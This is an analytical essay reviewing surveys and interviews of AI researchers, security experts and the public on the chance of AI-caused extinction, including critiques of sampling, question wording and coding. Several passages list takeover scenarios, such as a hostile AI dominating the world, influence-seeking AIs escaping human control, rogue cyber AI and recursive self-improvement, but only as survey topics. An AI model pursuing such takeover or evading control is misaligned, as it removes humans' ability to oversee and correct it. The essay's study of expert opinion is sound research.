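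People also decline surveys for reasons unrelated to their views on risk. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email to ask for more work. She suspected that the survey therefore attracted junior people. It probably did, but highly cited respondents gave much the same answers as everyone else, so an excess of junior respondents would not distort the overall results much. Mitchell also objected that the list of venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The results can't be corrected for that omission, because AI Impacts never invited people who publish only at those conferences.

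A better design would measure the bias directly. Lilly suggested picking a smaller random sample, perhaps 4,000 people, and paying each more. Grace replied that the team had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people had answered. AI Impacts' later account of its methods nevertheless lists paying some respondents much more than $50 as a way to estimate the remaining bias. If people who answered only because of the higher payment gave lower answers, that would be the first direct evidence for the critics.

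### Two dates for the same milestone

The survey's combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of automating every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance of automating every occupation until 2116. This 69-year gap makes little sense, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one complicated task. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, or very nearly every job.

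The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. Grace and colleagues describe two differences between the questions that could have contributed to it. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those dating the automation of occupations may have allowed for wars or bans. Before giving that date, they also had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked only about "every task".

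The team's method of combining the answers may have widened the gap further. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's post, distrusted any extrapolation from these curves because their shape is an assumption. That assumption matters most for distant dates. The team asked half of the respondents for probabilities at fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. If someone put the chance of full automation within 50 years below 50%, the year their curve reached 50% depended on its assumed shape.

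Forecasts varied with the form of the question even when the definition of HLMI was the same. A random half of the respondents were given probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and estimated the year in which the chance of HLMI would reach each one. The other half were given years and estimated the probabilities. The 50 per cent point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's.

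Different people answered the different versions, so the results don't show that individual researchers contradicted themselves. They do suggest that most had no settled forecast and made one up on the spot, based on whatever the question brought to mind. There is no reason to think their views about extinction were more settled. Changing "tasks" to "occupations" increased the forecast waiting time almost fourfold, from 24 years to 93. If a similarly minor change in wording could move the risk estimates by a factor of four, the median of 5 per cent could have been anything from about 1 to 20 per cent. That range is too wide for a cost-benefit analysis, though all of it is well above zero.

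Comparisons between years are more reliable because AI Impacts has kept the wording of its questions almost the same. If the wording leads people to give dates that are too late or probabilities that are too high, it should shift their answers by a similar amount each time.

### Two per cent or one in thirty million

The Forecasting Research Institute found a difference far larger than a factor of four when it surveyed the public. Ezra Karger, its research director, described the experiment in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute recruited several hundred people online and asked them to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5 per cent for extinction from any cause and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI.

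The institute then went back to the same people with a list of eight or ten events with known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. This time they had to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The first estimate for AI, 2 per cent, was 600,000 times the second, 1 in 30 million. In a world of 8 billion people, that lowers the expected deaths from 160 million to about 270.

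The experiment changed both the answer format and the list of examples, so it can't show which caused the difference. Format alone has some effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", so a person trying to express the same feeling of danger might write a smaller chance in the one-in-X format. But this effect is modest and seems unlikely to account for a factor of 600,000.

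The examples probably mattered more. When the institute repeated the exercise without the lowest probabilities on the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. This looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. It also means that the estimate of 1 in 30 million is no more reliable than the estimate of 2 per cent. Many of these people seem to have meant "very unlikely" both times and taken the number from the list.

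AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that AI researchers do the same. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001 per cent, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10 per cent or even 50, and it is hard to see these answers as attempts to express a tiny number. If people gave high figures only because they had never compared small risks, those who had thought most about AI's dangers should have given lower figures, but their answers were similar or somewhat higher.

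The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because the public's answers changed in a way that AI Impacts finds hard to imagine. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million in the experiment. Karger also recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction, and put the chance at "maybe like 15%". People can evidently use large percentages to mean "low". The argument from the higher answers is better, and researchers are more used to numbers than the public is. But Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the experiment on experts or on superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions), so nobody knew how far their answers would fall.

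Round numbers raise a milder version of the same worry. Blake guessed that many researchers write 5 per cent to mean "small chance, don't know", and took the median of 5 as an upper limit on what the typical researcher believes. Suppose Blake is right, and everyone who answered at least 5 but less than 10 per cent on the HLMI question considered the risk negligible. That would remove about a fifth of the sample from the worried group and leave the 38 per cent who gave 10 or more. If worried researchers were also three times as likely to respond, the formula implies that 17 per cent of researchers would still see at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Rounding and non-response together therefore don't produce a consensus that the risk is negligible. That would take something like the answer-format effect at close to full strength.

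Blake also objected to ordinary averages and preferred the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to very low and very high answers. If two researchers answer 10 per cent and 0.001 per cent, their ordinary mean is about 5 per cent. Their odds are about 1 to 9 and 1 to 100,000, and the square root of the product is roughly 1 to 950, or about 0.1 per cent. With this method, the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million matters, as it should if people mean what they write. But the method fails if anybody answers zero, and it relies most on the tiny probabilities that people handle worst.

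Researchers can test question formats on events whose frequency is known. Karger described an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that compares ways of asking about unlikely events to find out which gives the most accurate answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways are better than others. Morris mentioned another approach, asking only whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. Either method would be easy to add to the next survey of AI researchers, and using it with a random half of the sample would be enough.

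### Whether AI researchers are the right people to ask

Even a survey that recorded researchers' beliefs perfectly might be weak evidence about the danger itself. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that specialists have often forecast badly even in their own subjects. Whether AI causes a catastrophe also depends in large part on how governments and companies behave, which even experienced AI researchers may know little about.

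The wide spread of answers is another reason for caution. If one researcher says 0 and another says 40 per cent, at least one of them is badly wrong. Averaging can cancel out such errors when people make them independently, but AI researchers read the same papers and go to the same conferences, so they may share their mistakes. Blake pointed out that people who choose to work on AI tend to think it promising, which could lead them to expect powerful systems too soon or to worry too little about the consequences.

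Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully, and noted that the survey did not ask them to defend their figures. He would prefer to fund research on each risk and benefit. Christiano largely agreed about the respondents, saying that typical researchers have not thought very seriously about AI's impacts but find a range of bad outcomes plausible. AI Impacts doesn't claim much more than this. It defends the survey by arguing that policy always depends on somebody's guesses about the future, and that people had long assumed nobody working in AI was worried. That would be strongly reassuring if it were true, but even rough guesses are enough to show that it is false.

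That defence works for the question of consensus. If someone argues that the risk is negligible *because* AI researchers agree that it is, they have already accepted the researchers as authorities, and can't then dismiss the survey by saying that researchers know nothing about the subject. Someone who never cared what AI researchers think can dismiss the survey, but needs another reason to believe that the risk is negligible.

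One alternative is to ask skilled forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters together with specialists in AI, nuclear war and biological threats. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) puts the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 per cent among specialists and 1 per cent among superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Superforecasters have real skill, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Karger wondered whether probabilities were the wrong thing to argue about, since people whose estimates of a risk differ tenfold might still agree on what to do about it.

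## Surveys that ask researchers what worries them and what should be done

A team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities. About 3 per cent of the answers named existential risk. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) present this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets, and criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to forecast it. Other writers have quoted the 3 per cent as proof that the field isn't worried about extinction. That is a much stronger claim, because the question asked only for each researcher's greatest worry.

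### Who answered in summer 2024

The team had no existing list of AI researchers, so it built one from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review. It collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language) and identified 165,226 authors. It emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, sent two reminders and offered no payment. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

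The team reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished, and the analysis uses 4,260 of them. AI Impacts' rate was about twice as high, at 15 per cent, counting everyone who answered at least one question. Low response is therefore at least as strong a reason to doubt this survey as to doubt AI Impacts'. But non-response probably matters little to the 3 per cent figure. If the researchers who worry most about extinction had been half as likely to answer as everybody else, the correction used earlier for AI Impacts would raise their estimated share to about 7 per cent.

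The two surveys also sampled different people. AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at six leading venues, whereas the UCL list required only one posted paper in four years, so it included scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Still, 75 per cent of UCL respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and 71 per cent had a PhD. About 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations. They came from 92 countries, led by the United States (25 per cent), the United Kingdom (11 per cent) and China (8 per cent), though the survey was only in English.

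Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) noted that the survey's answers predate reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before replying. The survey records opinion from before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026.

### What they wrote

The open question drew 3,718 answers. The team tried software that sorts texts by topic but found it unhelpful, so they sorted the answers by hand. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories, which the team then reduced to 51. An answer could go into up to three categories, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. The table gives the eight most common worries, followed by the categories closest to existential risk and the share of people who had no worries.

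| Greatest worry about AI, summer 2024 | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified safety fears | 1.6% |
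| Disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

Existential risk was the sixteenth most common worry, with roughly 126 answers. The most common worry made up only about one in ten answers.

The ranking depends on where the coders drew their lines. They put "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under existential risk, but had a separate category for disempowerment, which AI Impacts and many others count together with extinction. They also had one for alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems follow human values and stay under human control. If no answer fell into more than one of these three categories, they add up to 8.4 per cent, almost as many as misinformation. If the answers overlapped completely, the total would be 4.0 per cent. Adding advanced AI and unspecified safety fears could bring it to 12 per cent, but that is too generous, because one of the answers under advanced AI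 was merely "I think the most interesting one is AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system at least as good as people at most tasks.)

O'Donovan and colleagues do combine categories elsewhere. They group malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use as a single cluster of concern about what happens once AI reaches its users, and nearly 25 per cent of answers mentioned at least one of these. Comparing that cluster with existential risk alone makes the difference look larger than it is. A like-for-like comparison would be 25 per cent against between 4 and 8 per cent.

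The malicious use category could also include some existential worries, since a researcher whose greatest fear was that terrorists would use AI to design a pandemic would probably be placed there. Karanam, who did most of the coding, says that few of the people worried about misuse described a specific case, so it is unclear how many had something that extreme in mind. At least one clearly did not, writing that rogue superintelligence was no worry compared with what people do with far less intelligent systems.

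Another 3.8 per cent worried most that AI is a "black box", and one of them complained that the field still lacks a strong theory of what happens inside these systems. This resembles the concern about building superhuman systems from parts that nobody fully understands. But when the team asked directly about explanations, researchers were on average less concerned about them than the British public was.

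### How 3 per cent and 5 per cent can both be right

A researcher might see a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction and be almost certain that fake videos will damage elections within a few years. This person would answer 5 per cent, the median, if AI Impacts asked for a probability, but might well answer "misinformation" if the UCL team asked for one worry. The two answers are consistent, because how much people worry about a harm depends on how soon and how surely they expect it, as well as on how bad it would be.

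A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent might still name it as their greatest worry because so much is at stake, while a colleague with a higher estimate might name something else. The UCL team would then count only the first as worried about existential risk.

The UCL survey asked respondents an open question about their greatest worry and also let them choose several possible harms from a list. Only 9 per cent named misinformation in the open question, but 77 per cent chose it from the list, according to Tech Brew. Similarly, 4 per cent of the open answers were about privacy, while 65 per cent of respondents chose the use of personal data without consent from the list. The 3 per cent figure for existential risk also comes from the open question, so it measures how many respondents named it as their greatest worry, not how many were concerned about it.

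In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 47 per cent of respondents put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. If the UCL respondents held the same views, at least 43 per cent of them saw a chance that high but either named a different worry or described this one in words that the coders put in another category.

The UCL result is good evidence that extinction was not among most researchers' main worries in 2024, but weak evidence about whether they thought it could happen. People often worry little about dangers they sincerely believe in. Someone can know that heart disease is the thing most likely to kill them and still worry more about a deadline at work. Researchers who told AI Impacts that there was a 10 per cent chance of extinction could likewise have meant it and still worried more about fake news, though many of those figures were probably quick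 guesses.

Several headlines missed the distinction between being worried about an existential threat and being most worried about it. Karanam's title implies that researchers aren't concerned about the threat, though the article says correctly that 3 per cent were *most* worried about it. Karanam also concedes that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) omits the word "most". It then offers two opposite readings, either that money spent on hypothetical superintelligence is wasted or that the 3 per cent are right and everyone else is overlooking the danger. Both assume that the other 97 per cent aren't worried, which the survey didn't establish.

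O'Donovan and colleagues are more careful in their abstract, where they write that 3 per cent "prioritise" existential risks. But they conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", a phrase from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rather than as potential superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that 51 per cent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24 per cent disagreed. Many of these researchers seem to expect a technology that is far from normal, although some of the 51 per cent may have had something modest or distant in mind, since the team didn't define AGI or ask when it would arrive.

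### Whether open questions are better

The UCL team objects that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that a question about extinction excludes other ways of thinking about risk. The second objection is right, and few researchers in the UCL survey brought up extinction themselves. AI Impacts' surveys couldn't measure this because their questions about the probability of extremely bad outcomes all named extinction.

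The question was open-ended, but it was worded as if every respondent had a worry, and it allowed only one. The open format also moved some of the judgement from the respondents to the coders, who had to decide what an answer like "misused in the wrong hands" was about.

The objection about special access matters less here, because consensus depends on what researchers believe, whether or not they are right. An open question about worries can't show whether researchers agree that there is no existential risk, because someone who answers "jobs" might put the chance of extinction at zero or at 30 per cent.

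O'Donovan and colleagues also say that surveys asking for predictions mask the uncertainty and diversity among scientists. It would be fairer to blame the habit of quoting only the median, since AI Impacts' full results show how widely the answers vary. The UCL question also leaves out information, because it shows the variety of people's greatest worries but not each person's second and third.

The team expected, from earlier sociology of science, that the people closest to a technology would be the least certain about it, and says its results support this. But the variety of worries researchers name doesn't measure their uncertainty, because each researcher could be completely sure of their own answer. Measuring uncertainty would require asking them how confident they are.

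A better survey would ask the same researchers both questions, with the open one first so that the mention of extinction can't influence their answers to it. The results would show how many of them see a substantial risk but worry more about something else, and how many see no risk at all.

### Benefits, risks and the public

Tech Brew reports that 54 per cent of the UCL respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 per cent thought the two roughly equal and 9 per cent thought the risks greater. The team compared its results with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, in which 28 per cent thought the risks greater. In the same survey, 36 per cent did not believe that AI would have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the researchers.

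The public and the researchers were much closer on harms. Both groups chose from similar lists and ranked misinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the top three. They differed only on the fourth, which was worse customer service for the public and less social interaction for the researchers. The comparison is rough because one survey was global and the other British, and they were a year apart. But the team behind the global survey checked its UK-based respondents separately and found no substantial differences from the rest.

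The 54 per cent don't necessarily think the risk is small. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 2 per cent chance of death thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, but doesn't think 2 per cent is negligible. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey that supports this, in which Luye Bao and two co-authors grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Only 20.6 per cent were simply positive. Similarly, many optimists in the AI Impacts survey still saw a danger.

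### How fast AI should develop

In the UCL survey, about four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29 per cent agreed. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to want the fastest development. They were also more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5 per cent against 1) and less likely to name hype (2 per cent against 10). People who expect AI to become very powerful have more to hope for and more to fear, which may explain why the same group was both keener on fast development and more worried about existential risk.

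So part of the lack of concern about extinction may come from doubt that AGI is coming, rather than from confidence that it would be safe. O’Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76 per cent thought it unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Respondents could hold that view and still think AGI would be dangerous. In the same survey, 77 per cent prioritised an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI.

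The other policy answers have little to do with extinction. Two thirds of the UCL respondents thought the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects. A majority thought industry had too much say over research priorities. Only one in four would let companies train models on any publicly available text or image. Most also wanted advanced models to be open source, even though malicious use was the most common worry and anyone can use an openly released model. The team did not define "open source", so respondents may have meant different things by it.

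Support for a slowdown appears to have grown since then. On 7 November 2026, Sandle reported in Digital Journal on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems, known as frontier AI. Sandle added that unease about the pace of development no longer seemed confined to a small group of safety campaigners. The company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had already asked in July for the tools to control that pace.

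It is tempting to draw a rising line from the 35 per cent who preferred slower progress in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, through the UCL team's 40 per cent, to this majority. The questions are too different for that:

- AI Impacts asked which speed over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic.
- The UCL team asked about developing AI "as quickly as possible", and someone content with the current speed could disagree with that.
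- The 2026 figure is about frontier systems only, and adds people who want to slow down to people who want to stop.

The 2026 figure, as Sandle reports it, shows that a majority of the researchers in one survey wanted frontier development to slow or stop. That would be difficult to reconcile with a consensus that everything is fine, but it isn't a probability of catastrophe either, and it doesn't show how many of them feared extinction. The headline of Sandle's article mentions catastrophic risk and self-improving systems, but researchers can favour a slower pace because of jobs or cyberattacks.

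The American public leans the same way. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an October poll in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slowly. A September 2026 poll covered in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Sandle's figure combines slowing and stopping, although the two lead to very different policies.

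About eight in ten respondents to the October poll also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few people would call that unimportant when asked directly. The UCL question did not prompt researchers with the topic, and only 4 per cent of them mentioned alignment or control. The gap reflects the two types of question more than any difference between Americans and researchers.

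### The 36 per cent from 2022

A 2022 survey of specialists in language technology, the field that produced today's chatbots, asked about catastrophe without requiring a numerical estimate. IFLScience's *A third of AI researchers think AI could cause catastrophic outcomes* reports that 36 per cent agreed it was plausible that AI could lead to catastrophe this century "on the level of all-out nuclear war". In the same survey, 73 per cent agreed that automation of labour could plausibly change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

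These answers are useful as history because they predate ChatGPT's launch, which made AI risk a common topic in the news. Over a third of respondents already thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. But "plausible" has no agreed probability, and some respondents may have used it for a 1 per cent chance. All-out nuclear war would also not count as an existential catastrophe if humanity eventually recovered from it.

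Some respondents objected to the comparison with nuclear war and said they would have agreed with something less extreme. The team concluded that 36 per cent was an underestimate of those "seriously concerned about negative impacts" of AI. This is true for negative impacts in general, but the objections aren't a reason to raise the figure for catastrophes as bad as nuclear war, because the people who made them rejected that comparison.

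The press exaggerated this result, whereas it had played down the UCL one. Improve the News reported in the headline of *Survey* that 36 per cent of researchers "fear" a nuclear-level catastrophe, though they had only agreed that one was plausible. IFLScience wrote that a significant proportion of the field believed AI "could lead to humanity's destruction", which goes beyond what the respondents were asked.

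### Foreign policy and security experts

Two surveys from 2026 asked people who work on international affairs about AI disasters. These respondents know more about governments than most AI researchers do, which is useful because governments' responses will affect how dangerous AI becomes. But the surveys can't show what AI researchers believe.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected of AI by 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5 per cent thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI. More than 80 per cent expected AI governance to be fragmented. Over 70 per cent said a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change.

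Brandt and Segal infer from these answers that things will get worse before they get better. The last answer supports this less than it seems to, because a respondent could think a serious accident unlikely and still consider it the event most likely to make governments act. A "serious" accident could also mean a failed power grid, which is far less severe than human extinction. The experts' low expectations of regulators are more relevant, because many arguments that advanced AI will be safe depend on somebody making companies take precautions.

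The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, surveyed national security professionals, from former under secretaries in the US government to retired flag officers, for *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Most of them put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, supported the survey, so the choice of questions deserves some suspicion.

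Asking researchers how much risk they would accept, as well as how much they expect, fills a gap in both the AI Impacts and UCL surveys. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent but would accept only 1 per cent has reason to want a change of course, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent and would accept 20 does not. AI Impacts would have ranked the second person as more alarmed, and both might have answered "misinformation" to the UCL team. The same pair of questions would show whether AI researchers who answer 5 per cent consider that risk acceptable.

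According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 93 per cent of the security professionals favoured some regulatory standard, and 85 per cent wanted oversight to come before AI systems reached the capabilities in question. They agreed less about whether operators could regain control of a rogue AI built for cyber operations: 48 per cent said it depended entirely on how people had implemented it, 28 per cent were somewhat confident and 26 per cent were not.

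## Surveys and interviews of safety specialists and frontier researchers

In February 2026, a group of people who work on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. In 2023, published AI researchers had given 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment from AI. The specialists' figure may be higher because they have studied the question, which would give everyone else reason to move towards it, or because worried people become specialists, which would make it weak evidence about the risk.

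### The Summit on Existential Security

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. The organisers surveyed attendees before the 2026 meeting and published the answers of the 59 who gave permission. They admit that leaving out the others adds a further bias.

The mean was 34 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50. Nine people gave 70 per cent or more, and the highest answer was 95. The lowest was 5 per cent, which was also the median answer among published researchers. These respondents agreed that the risk isn't negligible, but not that catastrophe is likely.

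The 25 per cent is an estimate for all causes together, because the question didn't name AI as the cause. Most attendees presumably had AI in mind, given the meeting, but one respondent said that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" covers. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give very different answers.

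Differences in when respondents expected AGI explain little of the spread in their risk estimates. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, and the median respondent gave it a 50 per cent chance of existing by 2033. Those who expected it sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation.

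Of the 59 respondents, 43 said the field should put more effort into takeovers by people using AI, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average, respondents wanted slightly less effort on takeovers by AI systems with their own goals. The answers show that many specialists worry about AI that does exactly what its owners want, but not which danger they thought was larger, because the question was about where extra work would help.

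One critic objected that the summit had chosen invitees partly for their shared beliefs, given them memos by the best-known holders of those beliefs, polled them, and then presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. The critic estimated that the invitees represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about the subject. An organiser accepted that a meeting about existential risk selects for such views, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic supposed, because attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

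That is a reasonable answer about the memos but a concession about the guest list. Another critic named five groups that the summit might have missed, including academic machine-learning researchers, the campaign group Pause AI and the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An attendee thought about half of them were decently represented. MIRI and Pause AI are more pessimistic than most academics, so a broader guest list might have widened the spread of answers more than it moved the median.

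### Two surveys from before ChatGPT

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people at organisations working on long-term AI risk, including OpenAI, DeepMind and research centres at Oxford and Berkeley. Forty-four answered. Both questions asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, but each named a different cause. For too little technical safety research, the median answer was 20 per cent and the mean about 30. For AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30 per cent and the mean about 40.

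Answers to the question about unintended behaviour varied greatly between organisations. The five respondents from MIRI gave a mean of 80 per cent, while those from OpenAI gave about 21. Leaving out the MIRI five would lower the overall mean only from about 40 to 35, so they didn't create the result by themselves. (Some people named no employer, and a few of those may also have worked at MIRI.)

Individual answers varied even more. One respondent answered 98 and 96 per cent to the two questions. Another answered about 2 per cent to both, but gave humanity a 94 per cent chance of achieving AGI, so those low estimates didn't depend on AGI never arriving.

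Bensinger had predicted that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability above 10 per cent to a claim close to the question about too little research. Only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations who did safety or strategy research gave an answer above 10 per cent to that question. His wording may have raised the figures, because "drastically less" could cover the loss of a tenth of the future's value, which is well short of an existential catastrophe by most definitions.

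Nine months earlier, in August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had surveyed a similar population and found much lower estimates. They wrote to 135 safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. The median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe due to AI was 10 per cent, and the mean was 23 per cent. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, individual answers ranged from 0.1 to 100 per cent.

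A different mailing list and form were enough to change specialists' estimates by a factor of two or three, though exactly why isn't clear. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the 2020 survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's. The 2020 survey also had people choose from a list of answers, with fourteen options below 10 per cent and only two above 90, whereas Bensinger let people write their own number.

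The main purpose of the 2020 survey was to find out *how* specialists expected things to go wrong. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, its published summary, describes the exercise. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide 100 per cent among five scenarios and "other":

- A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and people lose control once those AIs are capable enough.
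- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- AI helps to bring about a catastrophic war between humans.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

The median probabilities for the five scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 per cent, so none stood out, and the median for "other" was 20 per cent. Individual respondents' estimates were less even. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, and 64 per cent of respondents gave at least three of the options no more than 10 per cent each.

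A specialist who gave the median answers in both parts of the survey would put the total risk at 10 per cent and each named scenario at about a tenth of that, or roughly 1 per cent. The specialists agreed that there is a risk, but no single argument had convinced them all, and a sceptic could fairly say that they had no agreed account of the danger. They might still be right about the total, because the risks from several unlikely scenarios can add up.

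Respondents also weren't confident in their answers. On a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die), the median was 2. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people in today's laboratories can likewise use a p(doom) of 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology.

The definition of catastrophe was also too broad. It included any existential catastrophe that different decisions about AI could have avoided, so it technically covered a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe AGI would have prevented if one had been built. Some of the 10 per cent may therefore reflect the risk of having too little AI. The survey's creators said they had intended the definition to be this broad but should have made that clearer.

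### Twenty-five interviews in 2025

Interviewers can ask for the reasons behind an answer such as 25 per cent, which a survey may not record. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research and whether this could lead to runaway recursive self-improvement.

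The team interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers it invited. It found seven through a literature search for terms such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through relevant conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. The team had asked those interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four had left one, nine were in universities, and five were at other companies or non-profits. Five were PhD students, though the paper calls all 25 "leading researchers".

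Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether the interviewee expected an intelligence explosion, and whether companies would release such systems or keep them internal. The interviewer later asked about the risks, how they compared with other risks from AI, and what governments or developers should do.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or regulate it.

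The method made such a large majority more likely. Many interviewees were included because they had written about the subject or knew people who had, and they had been discussing it for some time when the questions about risk came up. No one had to give a probability. The harms they described included lost jobs and one company gaining a permanent lead, and in 16 interviews they also raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Still, only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

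Researchers at frontier companies and universities differed most over how hard it would be to automate AI research. Most of those at the companies saw a fairly clear path through steady improvement of existing methods, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome.

The interviewees gave several explanations for this divide. Laboratory researchers said they had watched progress firsthand and seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. They also said their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Academics described a culture where people are rewarded for criticism and remember decades of broken promises about AI, and one said that people who raised the topic could be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed to selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave universities for the laboratories. More sceptical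 interviewees added that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate.

People who have left a frontier company could help test these explanations. They should still think the path is clear if seeing the technology up close convinced them, but the belief should fade after they leave if it came from the company's culture or its need for investment. The four former employees had mixed views, but they are too few to show much.

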